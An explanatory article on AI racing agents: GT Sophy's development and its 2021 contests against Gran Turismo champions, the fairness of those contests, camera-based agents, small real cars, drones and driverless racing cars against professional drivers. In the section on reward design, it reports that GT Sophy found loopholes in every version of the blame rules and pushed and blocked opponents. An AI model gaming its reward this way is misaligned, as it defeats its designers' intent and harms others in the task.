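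The policy kept changing after its overall performance had levelled off, becoming slightly better at one skill and slightly worse at another, so the team had to choose which version to race. It saved thousands of policies, filtered them by lap time and collisions, and ran those that remained through a set of skill tests called an "N-athlon". A committee then picked the best for a tournament, and the winners raced human testers at Polyphony Digital, who found faults that the automatic tests had missed. For example, Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) describes agents that moved aside when a human lunged at them from a safe distance, a move no AI opponent had ever made.

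### Why good manners were hard to write as a formula

Some contact is normal in racing. When deciding whether to penalise a driver, stewards consider who caused the contact and how it affected the other car. A penalised driver has to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. GT Sophy could detect contact with another car, but the game did not indicate who was to blame.

The team first penalized the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. This made the agent too timid. With very large penalties, it pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone.

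The team tried to improve GT Sophy by penalising it only for the collisions it caused. They considered training a network to assign blame but had too few labelled examples, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. The agent found loopholes in every version of the rules. In a test against Polyphony Digital's own racers just over a week before the July event, it pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively, and the racers warned that the stewards would disqualify it.

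In the week that remained, the team combined the two approaches. A small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, while larger penalties for rear-ending and unsporting contact discouraged the worst behaviour without making the agent too cautious around other cars. Small penalties for any contact had produced timid driving before, but by this time GT Sophy was much better at driving close to others and had better opponents to practise against. When Wurman and colleagues later removed parts of this scheme, the agents became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

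### The defeat in July

The human team for the head-to-head races was strong, although pandemic travel restrictions limited it to players in Japan. Takuma Miyazono had won both the Nations Cup and the Manufacturers Series in 2020. Tomoaki Yamanaka had won the Manufacturers Series in 2019, and Ryota Kokubun had come third in the 2020 Nations Cup. Shotaro Ryu had been runner-up in a national youth championship.

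Each race had eight cars, four of them driven by GT Sophy. From first place to last, drivers earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The third race, at Sarthe, counted double. The team with the best qualifying lap started from the odd-numbered grid positions, and the other team from the even ones.

GT Sophy won the first two races and led 40 points to 38. At Sarthe the human drivers finished first, second, fifth and seventh, which gave them 48 points to GT Sophy's 30. The humans would have won overall even if Sarthe had counted only once. Stewards gave the GT Sophy cars two collision penalties and a warning over the three races, and the humans one collision penalty.

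GT Sophy's qualifying lap at Sarthe was nearly 1.5 seconds faster than the human drivers' best, so it did not lose for lack of speed. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) attributes the defeat to three faults.

In July, each car used two policies, one for driving alone and one for driving in traffic. One car spun off the track after switching in the middle of a bend from the faster solo policy to the traffic policy, which could not handle the car's speed and position. The team replaced the two policies with a single, deeper network that learned to do both.

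Another GT Sophy car stayed about a second behind the leaders for most of the race and could not catch them because it was driving more slowly than it could, although the cars ahead were too far away to matter. The GT Sophy car that had spun set the fastest lap of the race once it was alone, which suggested that other cars were causing the slowdown. The team found very few moments in the training data with an opponent 30 to 75 metres ahead. The policy had come to rely on a simple signal that a car was somewhere in front, and it slowed down whenever the signal was on. The team removed the signal, added practice at these distances, and tested every later policy for unnecessary slowing.

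On the last lap, a GT Sophy car overtook Yamanaka for second place, but he retook the position on the next straight. The logs show that GT Sophy braked and let him through. Its training opponents had been too slow to pass it back, so it had little experience of being overtaken. The team trained stronger opponents and added a test that copied Yamanaka's move.

Four skilled players exposed all three faults, which occurred in situations that GT Sophy had rarely or never encountered in training. The faults had not shown up in its solo lap times, and the team's own tests had not covered them.

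### The win in October

The rematch came 111 days later, with the same tracks, cars and drivers. GT Sophy took first and second place in all three races, and the best human result in each was third. Its other two cars finished fourth and fifth at Seaside and Lago Maggiore, and fifth and sixth at Sarthe.

| Event | Seaside and Maggiore (GT Sophy–humans) | Sarthe, double points (GT Sophy–humans) | Total (GT Sophy–humans) |
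|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2021 | 40–38 | 30–48 | 70–86 |
| 21 October 2021 | 54–24 | 50–28 | 104–52 |

Part of GT Sophy's winning margin came from qualifying. It started from the odd-numbered positions and would have won 88 to 68 if every car had finished where it started. Its driving in traffic added 16 points to its score.

The start at Sarthe was still difficult. Eight GT Sophy cars could get through the first tight bends fairly smoothly, but some cars always bumped when humans were among them. The team used a policy that was good at starts, then switched to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. The GT Sophy car in pole position collided with a human driver, slid off the track and fell to last place. It recovered and won, passing Yamanaka for the lead on the fourth of seven laps, almost at the spot where he had passed GT Sophy in July.

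Sarthe also had the most incidents. GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings. Both sides also received several smaller penalties for leaving the track. GT Sophy therefore drove about as cleanly as the humans, with slightly more serious contact.

The evidence that GT Sophy was better at racing is much more limited than the evidence that it was faster alone. It consists of three races on one day and a friendly repeat of the Sarthe race straight afterwards, which ended similarly. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because GT Sophy would have taken both top places in all three races only about 1% of the time if finishing order had been random. But the team knew the tracks, cars and opponents in advance and had built tests from its own defeat. It is unclear how GT Sophy would have done against other champions who had time to look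 for new faults, as the July drivers had found earlier ones.

Wurman and colleagues acknowledge that GT Sophy was weak at strategy. On a straight, it overtakes at the first opportunity, sometimes leaving the other driver enough room to use its slipstream and pass it back. It also takes risks to overtake an opponent who is about to serve a penalty, when a human strategist might wait for that car to slow down. Both faults concern events many seconds ahead, and the October agent's training, as in 2020, discounted later rewards, so a metre gained 30 seconds later counted about 4% as much as a metre gained immediately. This may explain some of the impatience, though Wurman and colleagues do not test it.

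### What became of GT Sophy

GT Sophy is now a regular part of Gran Turismo 7, the next game in the series. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes its release history. In February 2023, players could race it on four circuits for a limited time. A permanent version followed in November 2023, with more than 340 cars and nine tracks. Version 2.1, released in March 2025, let players choose and tune the cars, and the number of cars has since passed 500. Version 3.0 was released in December 2025 as part of a paid add-on.

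For the network to drive hundreds of cars instead of three, the developers had to work out which facts about each car it needed. The type of drivetrain, meaning which wheels the engine drives, was one of the most important, while the car's weight was a poor guide to how it behaved in a race. The network also learned better when it processed these fixed facts separately from the changing state of the race.

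The released versions also have a different aim. Sony AI describes them as rivals that both beginners and advanced players should find achievable and fun to race, so a player who beats GT Sophy in Gran Turismo 7 has not beaten the system that defeated the champions in 2021.

Experts spent years adjusting GT Sophy's 2021 reward function. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses large general-purpose AI models to write reward functions from plain English descriptions. Researchers requested one agent that raced in reverse and another that drifted as much as possible, and human evaluators judged that both did so after one training run each. Another project adjusts GT Sophy's driving style with about 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for an earlier method. A third replaces exact data about other cars with camera images and motion sensors. Sony AI reports that this agent finished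 first against 19 opponents in each of three test scenarios.

The game's developers are still updating GT Sophy. Gran Turismo's *Announcing Free 'Spec IV' Major Update* (2026) promised GT Sophy's "next evolution" for December 2026, along with a harder level for advanced players in the paid add-on. *Gran Turismo 7 Reveals Spec IV Part 2 Update and More* (Nelva, 2026) gives the release date as 10 December.

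## Were the contests between agents and human players fair?

GT Sophy read the state of each race directly from the game, while its human opponents used a screen, steering wheel and pedals. Wurman and colleagues accept that such a contest can't be entirely fair and say they aimed to make it "fair enough". Some of the main differences they list favoured the human players.

| | GT Sophy | Human players |
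|---|---|---|
| Track ahead | Exact positions of 180 points on its edges and centre line | The view on the screen, including kerbs and surfaces beyond the edge |
| Other cars | Exact position, velocity and acceleration, in front and behind | Whole cars, with mirrors or a button to look back |
| Own car | Load and slip angle of every tyre | What the screen, sound and wheel convey |
| Controls | Steering, throttle and brake | Also gears, traction control and brake balance |
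| Commands | 10 a second | Up to 60 a second |
| Response delay | 23–30 milliseconds | 200–250 milliseconds, for professional athletes |
| Practice | Over 45,000 hours in one car on one track | Years of racing in many cars on many tracks |

### Exact data about the track and the cars

GT Sophy's privileged information included a map of the track ahead. According to Sony AI, the points on this map reached further ahead as the car went faster. A specialist who has lapped a circuit thousands of times also knows what lies round the next bend, so the map's main benefit was precision. That precision saved some lap time on Lago Maggiore, where Wurman and colleagues found that the agent was faster with these points than with distances to the track edge and curvature values, the kind of input the 2020 agent used.

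GT Sophy's map left out kerbs and the tarmac beyond the edges, some of which counts as part of the track. Players could see these areas, while GT Sophy could discover them only by driving on them. It had practised so much that this gap probably put it at little disadvantage.

The tyre data may have been more useful. A tyre's slip angle is the angle between the direction it points and the direction it travels. Together with the load on the tyre, it indicates how close the tyre is to losing grip. A player has to infer this from the sound, the picture and the behaviour of the car. At the limit of handling, a small misjudgement ends in a slide.

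In traffic, GT Sophy tracked cars behind it as precisely as cars in front, which helps when defending a position. It had never practised against opponents with blind spots, so it did not deliberately exploit them, and its training had not prepared it for drivers who failed to notice it. Players had one advantage here, since they could see each car's length and the direction it was facing, while GT Sophy represented each car as a single point.

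The difference in information doesn't change the lap times or the race results, but it weakens the claim that GT Sophy was the more skilful driver. Some of its accuracy came from the game's data.

### Reaction time and the rate of decisions

GT Sophy needed 23 to 30 milliseconds to communicate with the game and compute a command, while the reaction time often quoted for professional athletes is 200 to 250 milliseconds. At 300 km/h, a car travels about two metres in the first interval and 17 to 21 metres in the second. However, GT Sophy checked the state of the game only every tenth of a second, so a sudden event would wait 50 milliseconds on average before the next check. Its typical response to a surprise would therefore take about 75 milliseconds, roughly a third of the athletes' reaction time.

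To test how much reaction time mattered, Wurman and colleagues retrained the time-trial agent for Lago Maggiore with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds added to its inputs. All three versions beat the best human lap time, on the track where the agent's margin over human players was smallest, so fast reactions don't explain the time-trial wins. Nothing unexpected happens on an empty track. A driver who knows where the bend is can brake on time without quick reflexes, and an agent that trains with a delay can learn to act early.

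Reaction time may matter more in a race than in a time trial, because another driver may brake early or swerve. The delay tests covered only the time trial, so quick reactions may have helped GT Sophy drive close to other cars in the October rematch. Quick reactions alone were not enough to win, since the version that lost in July had them too.

GT Sophy's decision rate gave it no clear advantage. Wurman and colleagues tried rates from 5 to 60 decisions a second and found no substantial gain above 10. Competitive players use wheels and pedals that send the game 60 readings a second. People can't make 60 separate decisions a second, but they can press a brake pedal smoothly. In one corner at Sarthe, Igor Fraga's steering and braking followed smooth curves, while GT Sophy's moved in steps.

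### Gears, traction control and steering

GT Sophy's interface with the game gave it no control over gears, traction control (which limits wheelspin) or brake balance (how braking force is split between the front and rear wheels). Expert players change gear themselves and often use traction control at the start of a race. GT Sophy won without these controls, so their absence is no reason to doubt its speed, but it never learned to use them, which is part of what a racing driver does.

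GT Sophy could not brake harder than a person, because the game applied the same physics to everyone. Its steering is easier to criticise, because it set the steering angle directly at each decision and so could in principle change it more suddenly than a human could with a wheel. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* removed this possibility by limiting the change to three degrees per decision. When retrained under the same limit, GT Sophy was still about as fast as that paper's own agent, which beat the fastest human, so it did not need inhumanly abrupt steering to reach that speed.

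### Time trials from a camera picture

That agent is also the best reply to the objection about information, because it raced without a map. An earlier Gran Turismo agent, which Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021) trained on images, had fallen short. They argued that people rely on the game screen, while the best agents used compact, precise measurements. According to GTPlanet's *Polyphony Digital Helps New AI Deep Learning Study Using Gran Turismo*, their agent's lap time was within the top 10% of players and 4.5 seconds faster than the median, but about 3.3 seconds slower than the fastest human. The human laps came from the Mazda time trial in which an agent by Fuchs and colleagues had narrowly beaten every player a year earlier. At that point, exact track data looked essential for beating the best players.

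The 2024 agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image from the front of the car, with about one five-hundredth as many pixels as the game's full image. The researchers switched off the on-screen display, which shows speed and a track map. The agent received no tyre data, but it did receive 17 numbers that a real car could measure or estimate on board: its velocity, acceleration and rotation, the current positions of its controls, and its recent steering.

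Training still used exact track data. The critic received the positions of the track edges and centre line up to six seconds ahead, while the actor, the network that drives, received only the picture and the 17 numbers. The critic is used only in training, so the finished agent drove without the track data. When the researchers gave the critic pictures instead, the agent lapped more slowly, and in one training run it failed to learn any useful driving.

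This arrangement is like training with a coach who reads out exact measurements and then racing alone. It seems a fair way to prepare for a contest, although it requires a simulator that can supply those measurements.

The researchers trained the agent five times for each of three combinations of car and track, then had the fastest policy from each run drive 100 laps. Human players had entered online time trials with the same cars and settings.

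| Track | Car | Human players | Agent's laps that beat the fastest human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monza | Ferrari 330 P4 | 138,306 | 94.0% |
| Tokyo Expressway, at night | Nismo 400R | 131,598 | 99.8% |
| Spa-Francorchamps | Alfa Romeo 4C | 144,308 | 100% |

The agent passed the top 1% of players early in training and finished with lap times comparable to GT Sophy's. It lost time to GT Sophy mainly in bends, perhaps because GT Sophy could use its precise view of the track ahead to choose a better entry speed. But even without that view, the agent beat the best players, so the objection that agents have better information than humans weakens the claim that they are faster in time trials much less than it did in 2021.

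The agent gained and lost time against the fastest player throughout the lap. In one chicane (a quick sequence of bends in opposite directions) at Monza, it gained 0.24 seconds by driving closer to the track limits and slowing down only 16.5% as much as the human did.

Two inequalities remained, and the first was timing. Fetching pictures from the console took so long that the researchers paused the game until the agent had chosen its next command, which human players don't get. When the game ran in real time at Monza, the share of laps that beat the fastest human fell from 94.0% to 69.3%. For an agent that also trained in real time, the share was only 7.45%. The main results therefore overstate how well the agent would do under a player's conditions, although its typical lap still beat the best human lap when only the test ran in real time.

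The second was the accuracy of the motion data. The agent received exact velocity and acceleration readings and, as trained, depended on data far more precise than a player's sense of speed. When the researchers added 2% random noise to all the on-board numbers at Monza, every agent could still complete laps. With 4% noise, only a third could, and with more than 6%, none could drive. The agents had not trained with noise, and doing so might make them more tolerant.

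### Racing others from a camera picture

In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) extended the method to races against other cars. A single small picture doesn't show how fast another car is moving, or that a car has just gone out of view, so they gave the actor a memory, a part of the network that carries information from one picture to the next. Without it, the agent could not overtake other cars. They also blacked out the rear-view mirror, so the agent had less information about cars behind it than a player does. The critic again had exact data in training, this time including data on up to 14 nearby cars.

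In each test the agent started last and raced four laps against 19 cars driven by the game's built-in AI. Lee and colleagues measured how far ahead of the best opponent it finished and how long it was in contact with other cars. They compared the agent with Mikail Hizal, who won world-level Gran Turismo events in 2019 and 2020, and with Rodney Meza, a Sony employee with more than 25 years of experience who regularly ranks in the top 3–5% in online time trials. They also trained a version of GT Sophy against the built-in AI alone.

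On the Tokyo track, the agent won by larger margins than GT Sophy and both human players did. Lee and colleagues suggest that the camera helped it judge gaps between walls and cars, since GT Sophy receives each car's position as a single point, which does not show which way the car is facing. At Spa, the agent matched GT Sophy and beat both human players. At Sarthe, it beat the expert's results and most of the champion's, but it spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion did.

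The agent and the people raced only against the built-in AI, never against each other. The built-in AI in the earlier Gran Turismo game was slower than the median player, and it does not defend a position the way a champion does. The tests show that an agent can pass slower cars without exact data about them. They do not show whether GT Sophy could have beaten the four drivers in October with only a camera, so the objection about information still applies to head-to-head racing.

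### Practice in one car on one track

GT Sophy drove more than 45,000 hours for a time trial, equivalent to roughly 1.4 million laps of Lago Maggiore. A person driving three hours a day would need about 41 years to do the same. Jones, Gallo and Fraga had half an hour each on the day, on top of years of experience in other cars.

The length of an agent's training doesn't matter much if the question is who can lap a given car fastest on a given track. Training time is then a resource, like a team's budget. It matters more if the question is who drives better in general, because a person's practice carries over. Players can switch to another car or race at dusk and still expect to complete the lap.

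When researchers changed the time of day at Monza, and with it the light and clouds, the 2024 camera agent could no longer complete a lap. They also tested it in four other cars without retraining. It drove the less powerful cars fairly well but did worse in the more powerful ones, which reached speeds it had not encountered in training. The claim that each policy was "faster than the best humans" therefore applies only to the combinations of car, track and conditions it trained on.

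The human players also had some help preparing, since they could follow GT Sophy's ghost car during their time trials. Valerio Gallo said that he always trains with someone's ghost, and that although he could not get close to this very fast one, it brought him closer to his own limits. This help makes GT Sophy's wins slightly more convincing.

GT Sophy's developers could also prepare for human opponents. According to a timeline published by Gran Turismo, the first test races against a former top driver and the game studio's staff took place in March 2021, four months before the first event.

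### Few champions and many volunteers

Only three people took part in the July time trials, but the online records make up for much of this. The large number of players in those records is less impressive than it looks, because they chose to enter and most were far from the best. At Sarthe, Wurman and colleagues needed only 48 hours of training for GT Sophy to reach the level of the top 1% of players. Another 100,000 casual entrants would barely change the fastest human time, so the fairness of the comparison depends on whether the best specialists took part and how long they tried.

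A player's fastest recorded lap can also be beaten later. After the July event, Gallo improved his lap on Lago Maggiore by almost three tenths of a second, which brought him level with GT Sophy's typical pace there. A similar improvement would not have closed the gap at Sarthe, where Fraga was 1.8 seconds behind. The claim that GT Sophy is faster than human players is therefore less secure for Lago Maggiore than for the other two tracks.

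The comparison also disadvantages the agents because it uses each player's personal best, and the fastest player's is the best lap in a very large field. The 2024 agent had to beat that lap repeatedly over 500 laps, and it would have looked stronger against the same champion's average lap. Percentiles are harder to interpret because people who enter online time trials are not a random sample of players, let alone of drivers.

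The races give weaker evidence. Luck alone can hardly explain the October results, but the races were all against the same four people on one afternoon, so they are not independent tests of how GT Sophy would do against champions in general. The four GT Sophy cars are not independent either, since all of them would probably share any weakness one opponent found.

A short contest can detect only a large difference in skill. Under the usual statistical standards, eight races would be enough to detect a team that wins 90% of the time, but it would take about 150, which would be hard to arrange against champions, to distinguish a team that wins 60% of the time from an equal one. Lee and colleagues ran 500 races for each of their selected policies but gave each person only three attempts per track. They also let people restart after spinning off. This favoured the people by removing their worst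 results, and it meant the study could not measure how often a champion makes a mistake.

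## Do learned policies beat human drivers with real vehicles on real tracks?

The Gran Turismo agents raced in the same software they had trained in, so what they had learned about tyres and bends still applied. A policy for a physical car usually trains in a simulator that only approximates the car and the track, so it has to cope with the differences, known as the sim-to-real gap. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL controllers on real racing cars had been consistently slower than the best classical controllers. Since 2025, some learned policies for small cars have outperformed the classical software, and one has beaten a skilled human driver.

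### Where the sim-to-real gap comes from

Simulated grip is one source of error. Maximum cornering speed rises with the square root of friction, so a policy trained in a simulator that overestimates friction by 10% learns to corner about 5% too fast, which is enough to send a car off the track at the limit of handling. Grip also varies within a real track. Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*, cite measurements in which it commonly varied by 50% around a single circuit.

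When a policy requests a new steering angle, there is a delay while a motor turns the wheels. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, the 2025 study of radio-controlled cars, models the wheels as turning at a rate equal to the difference between the requested angle and the current one, divided by a constant *T*. After *T* seconds they have made about 63% of the change. If *T* were a tenth of a second, a car moving at 3 metres per second would travel 30 centimetres in that time, on a track only a metre wide.

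The researchers first made the simulator more accurate. An expert drove the car for 36 minutes on several tracks while instruments recorded its motion 100 times a second. They then adjusted the simulator's tyre, motor and steering parameters until the simulated car followed the recorded one over stretches of 85 readings, which is harder than matching single readings because small errors add up. A policy trained in a simulator without the lag turned into bends too late, and its best lap on the real track took 6.43 seconds, against 5.56 seconds for the policy trained with the lag included.

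No simulator is exact, so engineers also use domain randomisation, which means randomly varying the simulated physics during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one version. In the radio-controlled car study, each training episode multiplied parameters such as friction by a random factor close to 1. The more the friction varied, the less the real car strayed off the track, but the slower it lapped. Varying every parameter, including mass and weight distribution, slowed the car further and made it leave the track more than varying friction alone. The policy had no memory, so it could not use the last few seconds of driving to adapt to the current physics, and had to drive cautiously enough for every version. The researchers settled on small variations in friction, with a standard deviation of 2%.

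The choice of commands also mattered. A version of the policy that set wheel speed directly scored as well as the others in simulation, but on the real track it often overshot the edge by more than 20 centimetres and could not complete ten laps without crashing. The version that raced could change wheel speed only at a limited rate. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, used randomised simulation for a harder manoeuvre, and their one-tenth-scale car could hold a controlled slide around curves and while changing direction.

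Another remedy is to train on the car itself, which avoids simulator errors, but a policy can need more practice than a physical car can do. The radio-controlled car policy trained for 120 million steps of a twentieth of a second each, or about 69 days of continuous driving. Hildisch and colleagues reduced the practice needed by keeping a classical controller in charge and training a policy to correct it. The policy could adjust the steering by up to about 9 degrees, and could lower the target speed by up to 0.5 metres per second or raise it by up to 2. When the car left the track, the classical controller steered it back and training resumed. After training for one battery charge, which lasted 20 to 33 minutes, the corrected controller beat the original.

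### A small car against a national finalist

The radio-controlled car study is the only direct test of a learned policy against an expert human with a real car. It used a one-eighth-scale, four-wheel-drive car on an L-shaped track 17 metres long. The human driver, who had placed fifth in the Polish indoor championships, received the track layout a week in advance, chose how the throttle should work, set the motor's power limit to suit his style and practised for two hours. He, the policy and an MPC controller then each drove 20 laps.

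| Driver | Fastest lap (s) | Average lap (s) | Time and distance off track per lap (m·s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL policy | 5.561 | 5.768 ± 0.10 | 0.0022 |
| MPC controller | 5.639 | 5.804 ± 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| Human expert | 5.847 | 5.939 ± 0.19 | 0.0197 |
| RL policy trained without the lag | 6.430 | 6.785 ± 0.22 | 0.0012 |

The fastest laps count only if the car stayed within the track. The last column sums the car's distance beyond the edge over time, so briefly going a few centimetres over adds very little.

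The policy's fastest lap was 0.29 seconds quicker than the driver's, and its average lap was 0.17 seconds quicker. If laps are independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.05 seconds between two 20-lap averages, so the policy was almost certainly faster than this driver on this track. The policy's average differed from the MPC controller's by less than 0.04 seconds, which is too small to show which was faster.

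The MPC controller also beat the driver. Both it and the learned policy received the car's position and speed from a motion-capture system, a set of cameras that track an object precisely, and both relied on a physical model fitted to this particular car. The driver stood on a raised platform and judged everything by eye. An engineered controller with the same data achieved most of the policy's advantage over him, so RL accounts for only a small part of it.

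The surface probably hurt him as well. Tracks for this sport are often carpeted for grip, but the test track was slippery, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have kept him from using the car's full ability. By their measure, he strayed off the track nine times as much as the policy did. He had only two hours to adapt to the unfamiliar surface, while the policy had trained for the equivalent of 69 days with a simulation of it. A rematch on carpet, with the simulator refitted to match, would show how much of the gap was due to the surface. The researchers describe their policy as the first trained by RL to beat an expert human at racing radio-controlled cars, but the evidence is a win over one good competitor on one track that suited the programs.

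The time gains seem to come from driving skill. The policy and the human driver took similar racing lines, but the policy began the lap with a tighter arc that gained no time at first and put the car in a better position for what followed. In the middle of the lap, it gained about 0.14 seconds by taking a shorter route at the same speed as the driver. It gained another 0.15 seconds by carrying more speed into the last corner.

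### Small cars that have beaten only other software

A human expert is expensive to bring into a laboratory, and most results with small cars come from races against controllers. On a 41-metre track, Hildisch and colleagues' corrected controller reached a best lap of 9.26 seconds, against 10.41 for the classical controller alone. A policy they trained to drive without any classical controller reached 9.65 seconds after 82 minutes of practice. They did not compare either system with a human driver.

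Beating a controller is more impressive when the controller is fast. In the same experiment, an MPC controller took 11.86 seconds, 14% longer than the simpler classical method. In the radio-controlled car study, the MPC controller was nearly as fast as the learned policy.

Results on the bar for learned policies also vary widely:

- In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three pre-trained policies on a real car. After 15 minutes all three beat a classical controller of the type that Hildisch and colleagues used, and the fastest beat it by 6.4%.
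- *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports laps over 12% faster than those of Stanley, a standard steering controller, on a track modelled on a real one.
- In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025), two learned policies had slower average lap times than Follow the Gap, a controller that simply steers towards open space.

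Follow the Gap has no information about the track ahead, which Hildisch and colleagues say often makes it lag behind other methods. A policy that loses to it is far from expert human level, even though it was trained with the same family of methods as the policy that beat the Polish driver.

Learned policies can also be less reliable than the software they beat. Hildisch and colleagues counted how often each car crossed the track boundary before completing 20 clean laps. The classical controller never did, while the one with learned corrections sometimes clipped corners. When they moved three trained policies to a second track without further practice, one beat the classical controller after a single collision, but the other two were so unstable that the team stopped the runs. Another battery charge of practice fixed this, and those policies then lapped more consistently than ones trained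 only on the second track. A human driver would also need a few laps to learn a new circuit, but could probably complete those laps.

### Drones that have beaten champions

The strongest wins over human champions with physical vehicles have been in drone racing. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, mostly at the University of Zurich, described the racing drone Swift in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Nature). Swift flew with an onboard camera, motion sensors and computer, and won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. The team trained its policy in simulation, measured how the real drone's behaviour differed from the simulator's predictions, and trained the policy further with those differences included. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of a professional league at an event in Abu Dhabi. These wins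 are much better evidence than the small-car result that a learned policy can outperform champions outside a simulator. The evidence applies only partly to cars, because drones have no tyres that can suddenly lose grip.

### Daniil Kvyat and the Abu Dhabi league

The best-known contests between people and full-size driverless cars take place in the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL). The organisers supply single-seaters based on a car from Super Formula, a Japanese racing series, and teams write the software that drives them. Each year the league has also compared the cars with Daniil Kvyat, who raced in Formula 1 between 2014 and 2020.

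At the first event, in April 2024, Kvyat was about 10 seconds faster, according to GPblog's *Former F1 driver takes AI-driven car challenge in showcase event*. The teams' figures conflict slightly. Politecnico di Milano's *Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League* (2024) reports that its car's lap of 117.854 seconds, the fastest driverless lap of the event, was 12% longer than Kvyat's. Hoffmann and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), put their slower lap of 118.985 seconds within 10% of his. The Milan figure implies that Kvyat took about 105 seconds and the Munich figure that he took more than 108, so they cannot both be right about the same lap. By either figure, the driverless cars were roughly a tenth slower. A second contest, planned for Suzuka in Japan that November, ended early when the driverless car spun its wheels at a hairpin and crashed on its warm-up lap.

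On 15 November 2025, Kvyat lapped Yas Marina faster than TUM's car, Hailey. His best lap was 57.57 seconds and Hailey's was 59.15, according to Inc. Arabia's *A2RL Season 2 Delivers World’s First Six-Car Autonomous Grand Final*. TUM (2025) gives almost the same times in its press release. Kvyat followed Hailey for ten laps and finished behind it, which some outlets took as a victory for the machine. SlashGear's *Human F1 Driver Faces Off Against AI Race Cars* reverses the gap, reporting that Hailey outpaced Kvyat by 1.58 seconds.

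Hailey was ahead because Kvyat had started 10 seconds behind it. Gaining 1.58 seconds a lap, Kvyat could close that gap in seven laps, but according to GPblog the organisers had never intended him to overtake, and he stayed behind the car. Markus Lienkamp, who leads the TUM team, told Khaleej Times' *Human vs AI at Yas Marina* (2025) that the aim was to demonstrate speed.

The league describes its progress as a drop in the gap from 10 seconds to 1.58, which overstates the improvement because the 2025 event used a shorter layout. Laps took under a minute, compared with nearly two minutes in 2024. As a share of lap time, the gap fell from about 10% to 2.7%, which is still a large improvement in 19 months.

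TUM's press release describes the performance as "on a par with a professional racing driver", although it also reports that the car was 1.6 seconds slower. Lienkamp argued that the lap would have met Formula 1's qualifying rule, which requires a driver to be within 7% of the fastest. That rule is meant to exclude cars too slow to race safely. Tenths of a second decide the order among the front-runners, so 1.58 seconds is a wide gap at that level.

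### A soft human benchmark

Three weeks before the duel, a driverless car had apparently beaten a professional's lap time. Awan (2025), in *Autonomous racer beats human driver benchmark lap at A2RL Season 2 qualification*, reports that the car, from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia's Unimore team, lapped the short layout in 58.87 seconds, against a human benchmark of 59.20. Awan gives the margin as seven hundredths of a second, but the two times differ by 0.33 seconds.

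The benchmark came from a professional driver's data-collection laps, which are not necessarily driven at full speed. Kvyat's lap of 57.57 seconds in November was 1.6 seconds faster than that benchmark and 1.3 seconds faster than Unimore's record. The machine therefore beat the benchmark lap but not Kvyat's.

Hailey went faster in the league's final, soon after the duel. TUM MIRMI's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi* reports a best lap of 58.1 seconds there, about half a second slower than Kvyat's best. The two laps came from separate runs, so differences in tyres and track temperature may have favoured either car. Kvyat also spent part of his run behind another car, which may have slowed him.

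The latest comparison comes from Imola in Italy, where the league held its first race outside Abu Dhabi on 5 September 2026. In testing, the fastest driverless lap came within 0.85 seconds of a benchmark set by Juju Noda, a Super Formula driver, according to NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world’s first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026). That is a little under 1% of Unimore's pole lap of 97.314 seconds. The gap is smaller than Kvyat's, but the driver and circuit are different, and the benchmark is the kind of lap that proved undemanding in 2025, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 2.7% reflects better software.

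| Circuit and date | Driverless lap | Human lap | Driverless car's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yas Marina, full circuit, April 2024 | 1:57.854 (Politecnico di Milano) | Kvyat | About 10 s, or 9–12% |
| Yas Marina, short layout, October 2025 | 58.87 s (Unimore) | 59.20 s, professional collecting data | 0.33 s ahead |
| Yas Marina, short layout, November 2025 | 59.15 s (TUM) | 57.57 s, Kvyat | 1.58 s, or 2.7% |
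| Imola, September 2026 testing | Not stated | Noda | Within 0.85 s, or about 1% |

The cars perform much worse when they have to react to each other. At Imola, TUM's car had a technical fault on the formation lap and never started the race. Unimore's car was leading when a fault slowed it sharply and the car close behind ran into it, according to the league's press release in City AM (2026). Three of the five cars were out, and the winner had started fourth. In Abu Dhabi the year before, the leader hit a slow car it was lapping.

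### The Nürburgring and the student races

In June 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi sent a YU7 GT, a 990-horsepower electric SUV, around the Nürburgring Nordschleife with nobody in the driver's seat. It took 10 minutes 29.483 seconds, according to Carscoops' *Think You Could Beat This Driverless Xiaomi Around The Ring?*. A month earlier, a racing driver had taken 7 minutes 22.76 seconds in the same model. The driverless car took more than three minutes, or 42%, longer.

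Most of that gap is due to caution. The car left wide margins in the bends, and its speed limiter held it at 210 km/h on the long final straight, although Carscoops expects that the limiter added only a few seconds. Xiaomi was showing that a driverless car could finish a timed lap of the Nordschleife, which no other had done, so it had good reason not to crash. The lap doesn't show how fast such software could go, but it does show that a win in a game, such as GT Sophy's on the virtual Nordschleife, is still far from a win on the real track.

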